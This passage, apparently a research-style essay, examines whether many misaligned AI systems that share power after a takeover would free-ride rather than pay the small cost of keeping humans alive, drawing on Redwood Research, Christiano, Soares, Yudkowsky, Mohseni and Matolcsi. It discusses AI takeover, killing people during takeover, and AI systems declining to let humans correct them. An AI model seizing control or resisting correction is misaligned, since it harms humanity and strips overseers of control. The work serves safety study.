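# Would Many AI Systems That Care Slightly About Humans Pay to Keep Them Alive?

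## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day be able to run an economy without human workers and to take control of it from the people who built them. Researchers who study this possibility disagree about what would then happen to humans. Some expect AI systems with goals of their own to kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of putting the Earth to other uses. Others argue that such systems would probably keep humans alive, because doing so would take almost none of their resources and they may care about humans enough to give up that much. Most of this debate is about a single AI system, or a group that acts as one. The conclusion may be different if many separate systems share power and each can leave it to the others to provide the resources.

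### After humans have lost control

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. Misaligned systems are ones that egregiously go against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. It is not takeover if the systems buy the power from humans in deals they then honour. In the case considered here, many systems share this power, none can dictate to the rest, and none needs human labour.

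Large populations of AI systems already exist, but not yet as independent powers. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, but those agents all worked for one company. AI systems also still rely on people to do much of the work of restoring their shared computing when it fails.

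Once AI systems need no human labour, humans lose the most familiar reason to expect good treatment from them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a formal bargaining model to explain why. An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only in return for what they add to its output. When they add nothing, any resources it leaves them are a loss to it. Humans could then protect themselves only by threatening to harm the AI's interests, and Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove it, that such threats matter less and less as AI grows more capable. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* describes a slower and more peaceful way to reach the same outcome, in which keeping biological humans alive becomes an ever less profitable use of resources. The economist Robin Hanson answers that humans could live well on what they own,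 but that works only while property rights hold.

Humans in this scenario are usually compared to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, as Mohseni notes. There are still plenty of horses because, as *But why would the AI kill us?* points out, some humans care about them and enjoy having them around. Human survival would depend on whether AI systems care about humans in a similar way. Here "care" describes what a system reliably does and implies nothing about its inner life.

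### The hopeful argument, and what many owners do to it

The hopeful argument has three steps. First, keeping humans alive takes a tiny share of the resources of whoever controls everything. Redwood Research guesses that it would take well under a billionth of the resources AI systems will eventually reach. Second, AI systems are fairly likely to have at least a slight concern for humans, where a slight concern is a preference for human survival strong enough to justify giving up very few resources and no more. Third, if that concern outweighs the loss of those resources, AI systems will keep humans alive.

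Most of the dispute is about the second step. The third is almost safe to assume for a single ruler, because an AI that values human survival more than the resources it requires, and that acts sensibly on its preferences, will keep humans alive. Redwood Research allows for exceptions, such as an AI in a great hurry or one that never gets round to its smallest priorities.

Even with one ruler, the argument applies only to the period when AI systems are secure and expanding their industry. Redwood Research thinks that a tiny motivation would do little to stop AI systems from killing people during the takeover if killing made it easier. Counting every cause of death, it guesses that about half of all people would die in expectation and that the chance of literal extinction is around 25 per cent. It calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, so the numbers are best read as one informed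 person's hunch.

Suppose power is divided among a million AI systems that own equal shares of everything, human survival costs a billionth of the total, and each system cares enough to give up a billionth of what it owns. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If the systems split the bill evenly, each pays exactly what it is willing to pay. If one system pays alone, the bill comes to a thousandth of its holdings, a million times more than it would give. So no system will save humans alone, and each knows that its own share may save nobody if the others don't pay. Even a system that could easily afford the whole bill would rather another system paid it. Mohseni states directly that when several AI systems care about humans to some degree, a gift from any one of them benefits all of them, so each prefers that another give.

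This objection differs from two other worries about a world of many AI systems. The first is about a race. Redwood Research points out that if AI systems compete in a massive industrial expansion and cannot coordinate, a system that stopped to protect humans might lose a substantial fraction of its resources. But systems can leave the protection of humans to each other even when they are not racing and it would take only a trivial amount of resources.

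The other worry is that none of the systems would care at all. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AI systems with a thousand slightly different strange goals are no safer than one, unless at least some of them specifically want flourishing people to stick around. It concedes that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal on humanity's behalf, but it considers that target far out of reach. If this objection holds, the second step fails, and the question of which systems would give up resources to keep humans alive doesn't arise.

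### Public goods and moral public goods

Economists use the term "public good" for something, such as clean air or national defence, that benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they paid, and that nobody uses up by enjoying it. Free-riding is leaving others to pay for a good one values. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a group that researches how the transition to advanced AI might go, describes the preferences behind free-riding. Each person would rather pay a share than go without the good, but would prefer that the others pay for it. When everyone acts on the second preference, the good may go unfunded, even though everyone would have been happier paying for it. The usual remedy is for a government to tax people.

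A moral public good is a public good that people value because they think it ought to exist, not because they use it. Poverty relief in a distant country is an example. Forethought acknowledges that moral and self-interested reasons can overlap, since a person may want to prevent human extinction both to stay alive and for the sake of future generations. It traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman and takes the term from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who explained it in 2020 with a story about a kingdom.

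The kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, so the nobles receive about 90 per cent of all income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so he cares a million times more about himself than about any one peasant. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so doubling someone's income adds the same welfare whether that person is rich or poor. An extra dollar is therefore worth 10,000 times more to a peasant than to a noble.

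Consider a noble who wonders whether to give a dollar away. It would do 10,000 times more good in a peasant's hands, but he discounts that good by a factor of a million. What he gets for his dollar is

10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01,

or one cent's worth of satisfaction. He keeps the dollar. Then someone proposes a tax that takes a dollar from every noble and passes it to the peasants. It costs him the same dollar as before, but now the peasants receive a thousand of them, and his return is

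1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10,

or ten dollars' worth. He supports the tax, and so does every other noble, although not one of them would have given a cent alone.

The nobles gain less from each further tax increase as incomes draw together. Christiano says they stop gaining roughly when their total income equals the peasants' total income, which under his assumptions happens at a tax rate of about 45 per cent. He also says the nobles would prefer a 90 per cent tax, shared out equally, to no tax. This is correct, but only barely, because a noble judging by his own values would find the two almost equally good.

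With the same numbers, a noble starts giving alone once a single peasant matters to him at least one ten-thousandth as much as he does himself, which is a hundred times more than in the story. He starts to favour the tax at one ten-millionth. The second threshold is a thousand times lower because there are a thousand nobles. Between the two thresholds, every noble wants the peasants helped but none gives, and adding more nobles widens this range. This is the main reason to worry about slight concern spread over many AI systems, since slight concern is likely to fall inside the range.

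The story may support the objection more strongly than real life would. All the nobles care equally, but a noble who cared a hundred times as much as the others would start giving without a tax. Each dollar given also reduces poverty a little, whereas human survival might require only one AI system to pay, or might require every AI system to refrain from harm.

### A public good for whom?

AI systems correspond to the nobles in this question, and humans to the peasants. If one system sets aside what humans need to survive, every other system that values human survival benefits too, and the first system cannot exclude those that contributed nothing. In that sense human survival is a public good, but only among the systems that value it.

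An AI that is indifferent to humans gains nothing from their survival, so it is not free-riding when it declines to contribute. It also has no reason to join a deal that works by leaving every party better off, unless the others give it something else it wants. Adding indifferent systems therefore adds no new contributors, but it does add more parties that could harm humans while pursuing their own goals.

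The description also fails for an AI that wants humans in its own possession. People who are glad that wild horses exist benefit for free when others protect them, but a horse in a neighbour's stable is no use to someone who wants to ride. Similarly, an AI that wanted its own human population, to study or to display, would gain nothing from humans kept by another system. It could shut other systems out, and it would have good reason to pay the full cost itself. Free-riding would then not be an obstacle to survival, though humans would live on whatever terms their owner set. This follows from the economic definition and is not a forecast of what AI systems will want.

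### Survival, comfort and control

AI systems that all wanted to keep humans alive could mean very different things by that. Redwood Research notes that a system with very little motivation to do so might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Running people only as software would take the fewest resources and preserving the Earth would take the most, although Redwood Research guesses that even preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of all resources.

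*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems that keep humans alive might need almost no extra resources to keep them comfortable too. The essay contrasts humans with farm animals, which suffer as a by-product of what people extract from them. Superintelligent AI systems would have nothing to extract from humans, and making a good home for them would use only a fraction of the resources already set aside. This is a decent reason to doubt that AI systems would mistreat humans for profit. It is a weaker reason to expect good treatment from an AI that wants humans to exist but has no view on how they fare, and the essay itself assumes that AI systems would slightly endorse human welfare.

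However, humans and AI systems conflict over control of the future, because both want the same matter and energy for their own purposes. The same essay estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and it expects humans to end up permanently with a tiny fraction of them.

Mohseni shows why slight concern would not be enough. Suppose humans value being able to correct the AI, and would not trade all of that ability for any amount of comfort. Let c be the weight they put on control, ρ the probability that they use full control to correct the AI, and g the degree to which the AI's goal is fulfilled, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans end up better off than they were before AI only if

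α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c),

where α is the weight the AI gives to human welfare as against its own goal. With ρ and c at one half and g at 1, values picked here for illustration, α must be at least one half. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, an AI that cares just enough to part with a billionth of its resources has little reason to let anyone correct it.

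Mohseni's standard, that humans be as well off as they were before AI, is also much stricter than survival. When the model predicts that humans will fall below this standard, they may be poorer and powerless but still alive.

### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody can observe a world run by many AI systems, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers can use arguments and economic models, such as the story of the nobles, to work out what systems with given preferences would do, but not to establish that AI systems will have those preferences. Experiments on free-riding test whether people behave as the economic models predict when their own money is at stake. Similar experiments with AI models are more relevant, but today's models are not the systems that would hold power, and the stakes in a laboratory game are small or imaginary.

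Species conservation and refugee protection provide decades of real-world evidence about how governments decide who pays when many of them care mildly about those who can offer little in return. Both are imperfect comparisons for AI systems that care slightly about humans. They cost far more than a billionth of any government's budget, and governments answer to voters, who may care more or less than their leaders do.

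## What keeping humans alive would cost

The hopeful argument relies on the claim that keeping humans alive would take about a billionth of the AI systems' resources. Several writers have arrived at similar figures, but they count different things. The relevant figure is the cost share, the fraction of all resources the AI systems control that keeping humans alive would take. It depends heavily on whether "all resources" means what the systems own at the time or everything they will ever own.

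### The published estimates

Paul Christiano guesses that AI systems could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. Most of that gain would come from saving time. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thinks avoiding this would delay growth by closer to a month than a year.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, also attributes most of the cost to delay. His upper limit of a billionth is for preserving Earth. He thinks keeping people only as uploads (brain scans run as software) would cost closer to a trillionth. He is unsure how much more it would cost to house people in shelters. In the discussion under the notes, he guesses that keeping bodies alive would cost between one and a thousand times as much as uploading, because the main cost either way is a pause to collect everyone.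 Storing the scans without running them would cost even less, but he counts people as dead if their scans are never run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky instead measures what AI systems would give up in sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm), they would lose that much by letting Earth keep its light. He accepts that the amount is tiny but denies that this gives AI systems a reason to give it up, any more than a billionaire has a reason to give a stranger $77.

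People need far less energy than their planet receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need

8 × 10⁹ × 100 W = 8 × 10¹¹ W,

or 800 gigawatts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth. So 800 gigawatts is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output and 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the sunlight reaching Earth. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same 800 gigawatts in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, and answers that an AI would still compare human survival with everything else it could do with the power.

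The 800-gigawatt figure is a bare minimum. It covers the energy in people's food, but not the energy lost in growing that food or the energy needed to provide heat and air. An Earth that received only 800 gigawatts of sunlight would freeze, so the figure fits people in shelters better than people living outdoors. *Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay on what advanced AI would mean for living things, puts today's world energy use at 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, which is about 22 times what human bodies use but still only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

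### Why delay costs more than sunlight

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are steadily moving beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region a civilisation could still affect loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume every year, which is about 3 galaxies out of 20 billion. If AI systems want as many galaxies as possible and have to leave d years later because of humans, their cost share is roughly

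d ÷ 5,000,000,000.

An AI that delays by a month loses about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth covers delays from just under two days to five years. Greenblatt guesses that moving people into shelters would probably take less than a month. He thinks leaving Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. A three-year delay loses one part in 1.7 billion, or about 60% of a billionth. An AI willing to give up at most a billionth would accept that, but would refuse a ten-year delay.

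AI systems would lose far less by leaving humans the sunlight than by delaying. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Giving humans the Sun outright would lose AI systems one star, while a month's delay would lose them about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars.

Ord's proportions stay much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or faster. They depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which Ord says is the leading theory but not settled science. They matter only to AI systems that want distant galaxies. Ord uses the numbers to argue against hurrying, since a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

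### Leaving a gap for Earth

Yudkowsky's figure of one part in 2.2 billion assumes that a swarm of collectors can let through only the light that lands on Earth. But Earth moves, and collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than it does. *Welfare Biology and AI* argues that if the collectors can't steer, the swarm needs an empty ring along Earth's whole orbit. For a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it estimates that the ring would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, about 100,000 times the gap needed at any one moment. If the collectors can move aside whenever they would come between Earth and the Sun, the share of sunlight given up falls back to roughly Yudkowsky's figure.

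Both of the essay's numbers are too low, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from its whole disc. The ring at Mercury's distance must therefore be about 0.85 degrees wide, and it covers about 0.7 per cent of the swarm. Even a gap that follows Earth covers about one part in 70,000. Anything in free orbit around the Sun also crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, so collectors without engines could not stay out of the empty ring.

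However, AI systems could redirect sunlight to Earth instead of leaving a gap. A commenter on *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* points out that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably do this with few resources. It would need to deliver only the light that Earth receives now. If two thirds of the energy were wasted on the way, this would take about one part in 700 million of the Sun's output. The claim about the ring is therefore a fair objection to a crude swarm, but it doesn't establish the minimum energy needed to keep Earth lit.

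Keeping humans alive would also take some engineering. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. *Welfare Biology and AI* adds that broken collectors would drift into the way if nobody maintained the swarm.

### A large share at first

Most of these fractions are tiny because they are shares of the resources of a star or of billions of galaxies. AI systems that had just taken control would have neither. If their output were ten times the world's output today, keeping everyone at today's level of consumption would take about a tenth of it. At a hundred times today's output, it would take about a hundredth, and the share would fall to a billionth only once output had grown a billionfold.

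An industry that large would use about 100,000 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if people received only their 800 gigawatts, AI industry would need about 5,000 times the energy of that sunlight before 800 gigawatts was as little as a billionth of its power, and by then it would have to be mostly in space. An AI that would never give up more than a billionth of its current income would therefore let humans starve long before it became rich enough to feed them.

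A patient AI would do a different sum, because it cares how much support for humans reduces its resources in the end. Suppose that AI systems reinvest everything humans do not consume, that human consumption stays fixed, and that humans take a share s of output at the start. If output would otherwise double every T years, supporting humans indefinitely sets growth back by

T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)).

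If s is a tenth and T is one year, both values invented for illustration, the setback is about eight weeks. At Ord's rate, a delay that long loses one part in 33 billion of the reachable galaxies. Supporting humans therefore takes a tenth of today's income but almost none of the eventual total.

This sum leaves out the use of Earth as an industrial site. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* argues that what AI systems would really give up is the chance to bulldoze Earth immediately and turn it into the most efficient industrial base possible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that starts on Earth and could boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Heat limits how much industry can share the surface with people. By the figures in *Welfare Biology and AI*, waste heat equal to 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight, nearly a hundred times today's energy use, would warm the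 planet by about 0.7°C. To grow far beyond that without harming people, AI systems would have to build elsewhere.

If AI systems took Earth apart, keeping humans alive would become more expensive. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence) distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. Air and a tolerable climate are free while Earth is intact, but they become complicated manufactured goods once machines start dismantling it. An AI that would have paid a dollar for someone's survival will not pay for a space habitat.

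Nobody knows how long keeping humans alive would take a noticeable share of the AI systems' resources. *Welfare Biology and AI* describes a swarm design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that would take 31 years to build from the material of Mercury, with sunlight on Earth hardly changing for the first 27. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* reworks their model and suggests 20 to 60 years. Some forecasters expect swarms within a few years of AI systems taking over AI research, but *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) calls for harder thinking about what building one would take. Slower construction would give humans more time under normal sunlight, but keeping them alive would also take a noticeable share of resources for longer.

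### Impatient AI systems and rivals

Keeping humans alive looks like a small loss only to a patient AI. An AI that values next year's results 1 per cent less than this year's would treat a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, which is about 50 million times the loss to a patient AI. The loss from a month's delay would stay below a billionth only if the AI discounted the future by no more than about one part in 80 million a year.

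Redwood Research thinks, however, that impatience makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from rewards that arrive late and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. This argument is sensible, but it gives little reassurance about an impatient AI that has already taken over.

Rivalry can have a similar effect even if every AI is patient. If all the systems pause together for a month, they lose one part in 60 billion. If one system pauses alone while the others keep doubling their output every year, it ends up about 6 per cent smaller than it would have been. If the systems later divide the galaxies according to their industrial strength, it permanently loses about 6 per cent of its share. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict, where a few days can matter a great deal to one system but hardly at all to the whole group, is the most likely reason for humans to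 die after a takeover.

### Fraction or amount

Some critics reject measuring what an AI would give up as a fraction of what it has. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies, and an AI could do an enormous amount with them. These critics think an AI should compare human survival with the best alternative use of those galaxies, however many others it has.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains a thousand units from each star it uses for itself. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. That far outweighs the value of the solar system, so the commenter concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to spare humans. But by Ord's estimate, delay loses thousands of stars every second. A delay of less than half an hour would lose 8 million stars, so this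 AI would not wait a month, or even a day.

The fraction of its resources that an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive is the right measure for some kinds of AI. One kind values each additional galaxy less than the one before, so the last 20 are worth little to it. Another wants to respect the beings that already exist and will give up a small part of whatever it has to do so. Greenblatt has the second kind in mind, and asks whether humans who controlled the future would kill aliens who only wanted to keep their own planet. But if an AI places a fixed value on humans and values every additional galaxy equally, a tiny fraction is no reason to hope that it would keep them alive.

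The table below gives cost shares for three stages of growth. The shares for the first two stages are fractions of current output, calculated from the energy figures above. The shares for the third stage are the delays and fractions that Greenblatt suggests, converted where necessary at Ord's rate, and they hold only for patient AI systems that pause together.

| What AI systems preserve | Output ten times today's | Industry using all the Sun's output | All reachable galaxies |
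|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Unknown; depends on the power each upload needs | Under 1 in 500 trillion if each needs less than 100 watts | About 1 in a trillion |
| People in shelters | 1 in 200 for food energy alone; 1 in 10 at today's consumption | 1 in 500 trillion for food energy alone; 1 in 20 trillion at today's consumption | 1 in 60 billion for a month's delay |
| People on a living Earth | 1 in 10 at today's consumption, plus the land and materials left unused | 1 in 2.2 billion with perfectly redirected light; 1 in 140 with an empty ring | 1 in 5 billion for a year's delay; 1 in 1.7 billion for three years |

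## Whether AI systems would care even slightly

Even if keeping humans alive took very few resources, AI systems would need some reason to do it. Much of the debate about whether they would have one goes back to an online exchange between Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Christiano thinks AI systems could easily come to care slightly about humans. Soares thinks they might care about something related to humans, but probably not in a way that would help living people.

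### A small cost is not enough

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies by comparing such systems to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't give a stranger $77. That amount is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

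The comparison refutes the claim that AI systems with no concern for humans would spare them because doing so would take so few of their resources. As Yudkowsky says himself, Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. But the comparison is no evidence about whether AI systems would want humans to survive.

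Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI wouldn't choose between the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, because it could take both. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, who might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano replied in a comment that this leaves out the main issue, which is that with so little at stake for the AI, even a slight preference for humans to live or die would decide the outcome.

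### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano defines kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want, and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them get it. People kill cows for food, but he thinks they wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. He also thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weak creatures in general. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be only about $100 a year. In his comment on Soares's post, he says most societies would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

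Christiano understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. He finds this surprising because the AI would have to be a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed.

He gives two reasons to think that human kindness is not a fluke. First, evolution left people with a messy collection of preferences, and training may do the same to AI systems. The more preferences a mind has, and the less they depend on each other, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Second, a mind that uses a trillionth of its resources on kindness loses almost nothing by it, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove that kindness.

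Someone might object that every species will imagine its own quirks to be universal. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the species were not kind itself. He also doesn't think that kindness depends on developers solving the alignment problem, because humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks such a long list weakens Yudkowsky's case. If many separate causes each added a little kindness, other minds probably have their own mix of causes, and humans are less likely to be an extreme case. AI systems have some obvious possible causes of kindness, since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

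Christiano finds one difference between humans and AI systems convincing. Evolution shaped human preferences while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. Long training in situations where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it, but he doubts that kindness is such a liability in ordinary training.

A single example can't support a precise probability, but it counts against one very close to zero. Christiano claims little more than that. He thinks good arguments could bring the chance of kindness down to 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero. He also thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, partly because AI systems might fight each other.

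### Soares's many kinds of caring

Soares calls Christiano's notion "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many other connotations. He accepts that current humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But there are many other ways to satisfy preferences. An AI might grant every wish people make, in which case only the most careful would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

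Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into wiser creatures that understand friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship rather than simply grant its wishes. A tiny budget doesn't protect the weaker party if whoever holds it sees a slightly better way to spend it. Similarly, an AI that likes something about humans might replace them with a version it likes more.

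Christiano answers that most people who try to help someone will try something else if that person hates the help. An AI can see that humans don't want to die without working out what they would want if they were wiser. Soares replies that people might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This danger is real, but it only applies to people who are still alive. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

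Another participant, Oliver Habryka, doubts that kindness would survive deep reflection. People once cared about spirits that made the plants grow, and they stopped when the idea no longer made sense to them. A superintelligent AI might similarly decide that "existing weak agents" is a confused category, and care about beings that could exist in their place. Ryan Greenblatt replies that, by this reasoning, humans who reflected for long enough would also choose to end human life, which he finds implausible. He adds that many agents will make commitments before they finish reflecting.

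In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky restated their case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI's preferences would distort each other. Just as people who want to conserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them. Even the aim of "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.

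The two authors also doubt that AI systems would adopt a preference merely because it often appears in their training text. They suspect that humans pick up preferences from their surroundings because of peer pressure and a tribal past. They also don't think that good behaviour in training is enough to show that an AI would care about humans. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may do so for reasons that no longer apply once it can reshape the world.

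Their standard is a future in which people flourish, and in several of their examples the future falls short of it but nobody is killed. The greater threat to survival is that an AI might replace existing people. Christiano's answer works for an AI that cares about existing individuals and what they want, but not for one that merely likes having something human around, because that AI could be just as happy with a substitute.

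### Caring slightly and spending slightly

Even an AI that wants existing humans to live may not spend anything on them, because a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies. Let x be the number of galaxies the AI keeps, and let h be 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. Here are two ways to value the result, with v and w as the weight on human survival:

Constant returns: U = x + v × h, so the AI spares humans only if v is more than 20.

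Diminishing returns: U = ln(x) + w × h, so the AI spares humans if w is more than about 0.000000001.

With constant returns, an AI that valued human survival as much as 19 galaxies would still let everyone die. If the universe were a thousand times larger and saving humans took the same share of resources, the AI would have to value their survival more than 20,000 galaxies to save them. With diminishing returns, the weight it would need to place on human survival wouldn't change with the size of the universe, because that weight depends only on the fraction of resources given up.

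A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares an AI that cares slightly about humans to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would give up a small share of its resources however much it had. He finds this natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics see this as a human insensitivity to large numbers that a highly capable AI would be unlikely to share.

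Christiano's argument from messy preferences also has a gap, because whether one kind preference in a trillion is enough depends on how the AI combines its preferences. If the AI divides its resources among its preferences in proportion to their weight, a preference with a billionth of the weight gets a billionth of the resources. If the AI instead adds up all its preferences and looks for the best use of each galaxy, the same preference may get nothing.

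### Competition between AI systems

Competition among many AI systems might weaken a slight concern for humans even if training had produced it. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument expects that AI systems will build successors and that those better at seizing resources will multiply. Over many generations, this would wear away small amounts of caring unless the systems agreed early on to stop competing in this way.

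Greenblatt answers that caring slightly about humans puts an AI at almost no disadvantage, because it can do everything its rivals do to gain power and put off spending anything on humans until its position is secure. This works only if humans survive until then, which they wouldn't if the race for power made Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before that happened.

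With more AI systems, it is also more likely that at least one cares about humans. If, for illustration, ten systems each had an independent one-in-three chance of caring, the chance that none did would be under 2 per cent. But developers train AI systems by similar methods on similar text, so if one system lacked any concern for humans, the others would be more likely to lack it too.

### Payment from outsiders

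AI systems might also spare humans because others offered them something in return. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might meet aliens who value human survival and would trade for it. He also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in another branch of the universe might give some resources to the goals of an AI that they predict will spare humans here. Greenblatt thinks it would be enough if a tiny fraction of such outsiders spent a non-trivial share of their wealth this way.

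In the comments on his post, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens. But he regards most versions of this as death, since the bodies are gone and the scans may not be run for a billion years. A buyer might also want humans for a zoo, or prefer a stored copy to a living population. Greenblatt replies that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something humans consider as bad as being killed, though neither he nor Soares has any evidence about what aliens want.

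If another civilisation paid to preserve humans, it would presumably pay whichever AI system held the people or their scans. That system would then have a reason to bear the whole cost itself rather than leave it to other systems. But the buyers might free-ride on one another, since each would be happy to let another civilisation pay.

### The chance of being in a simulation

An AI might also spare humans because it suspects its world is a test. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this old idea into a detailed proposal. Suppose a civilisation like ours comes to own many galaxies after building an AI that shares its goals. The civilisation then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI takes over and permanently commits to leaving humans alone on Earth, the civilisation gives it ten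 real planets. If the AI harms the humans, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it gets at best a server to run on.

An AI that takes over our world can't be sure whether it is in such a simulation. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them if

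10 × p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be more than one in eleven. The AI doesn't need to be kind, but it does need to take the possibility seriously. Matolcsi accepts that the real cost might be a delay, which would lose the AI far more than one planet. The simulators would then have to offer more, and he thinks enough people would support spending one part in ten million of a successful civilisation's resources.

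Soares has objected that such civilisations may be too rare. If human success depended on 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would succeed. That is close to the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could barely secure one star for each of the other branches even if they traded away everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is the chance of success for any civilisation roughly like ours. He would estimate it from the position of 200 years ago, when much less was settled.

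Soares also sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks descendants of humans would have more reason than most to simulate this period. He seems right that an AI would consider these descendants, but it is a guess that they make up more than one in eleven of all possible simulators.

Matolcsi lists other ways the plan could fail. An AI might ignore arguments about simulations, or have goals so horrible that no decent civilisation would reward it. The plan would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win. He hopes that a future AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that people would honour the deal. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, also addresses unfriendly AI systems directly, giving them instrumental reasons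 not to exterminate humanity.

Matolcsi considers a single AI that takes over and prevents others from arising. If many systems shared power, the simulators could reward each one for its own conduct, so none would gain by leaving others to protect humans. If the simulators instead rewarded every system whenever humans survived, each could still hope that another would protect them.

### Two sets of estimates

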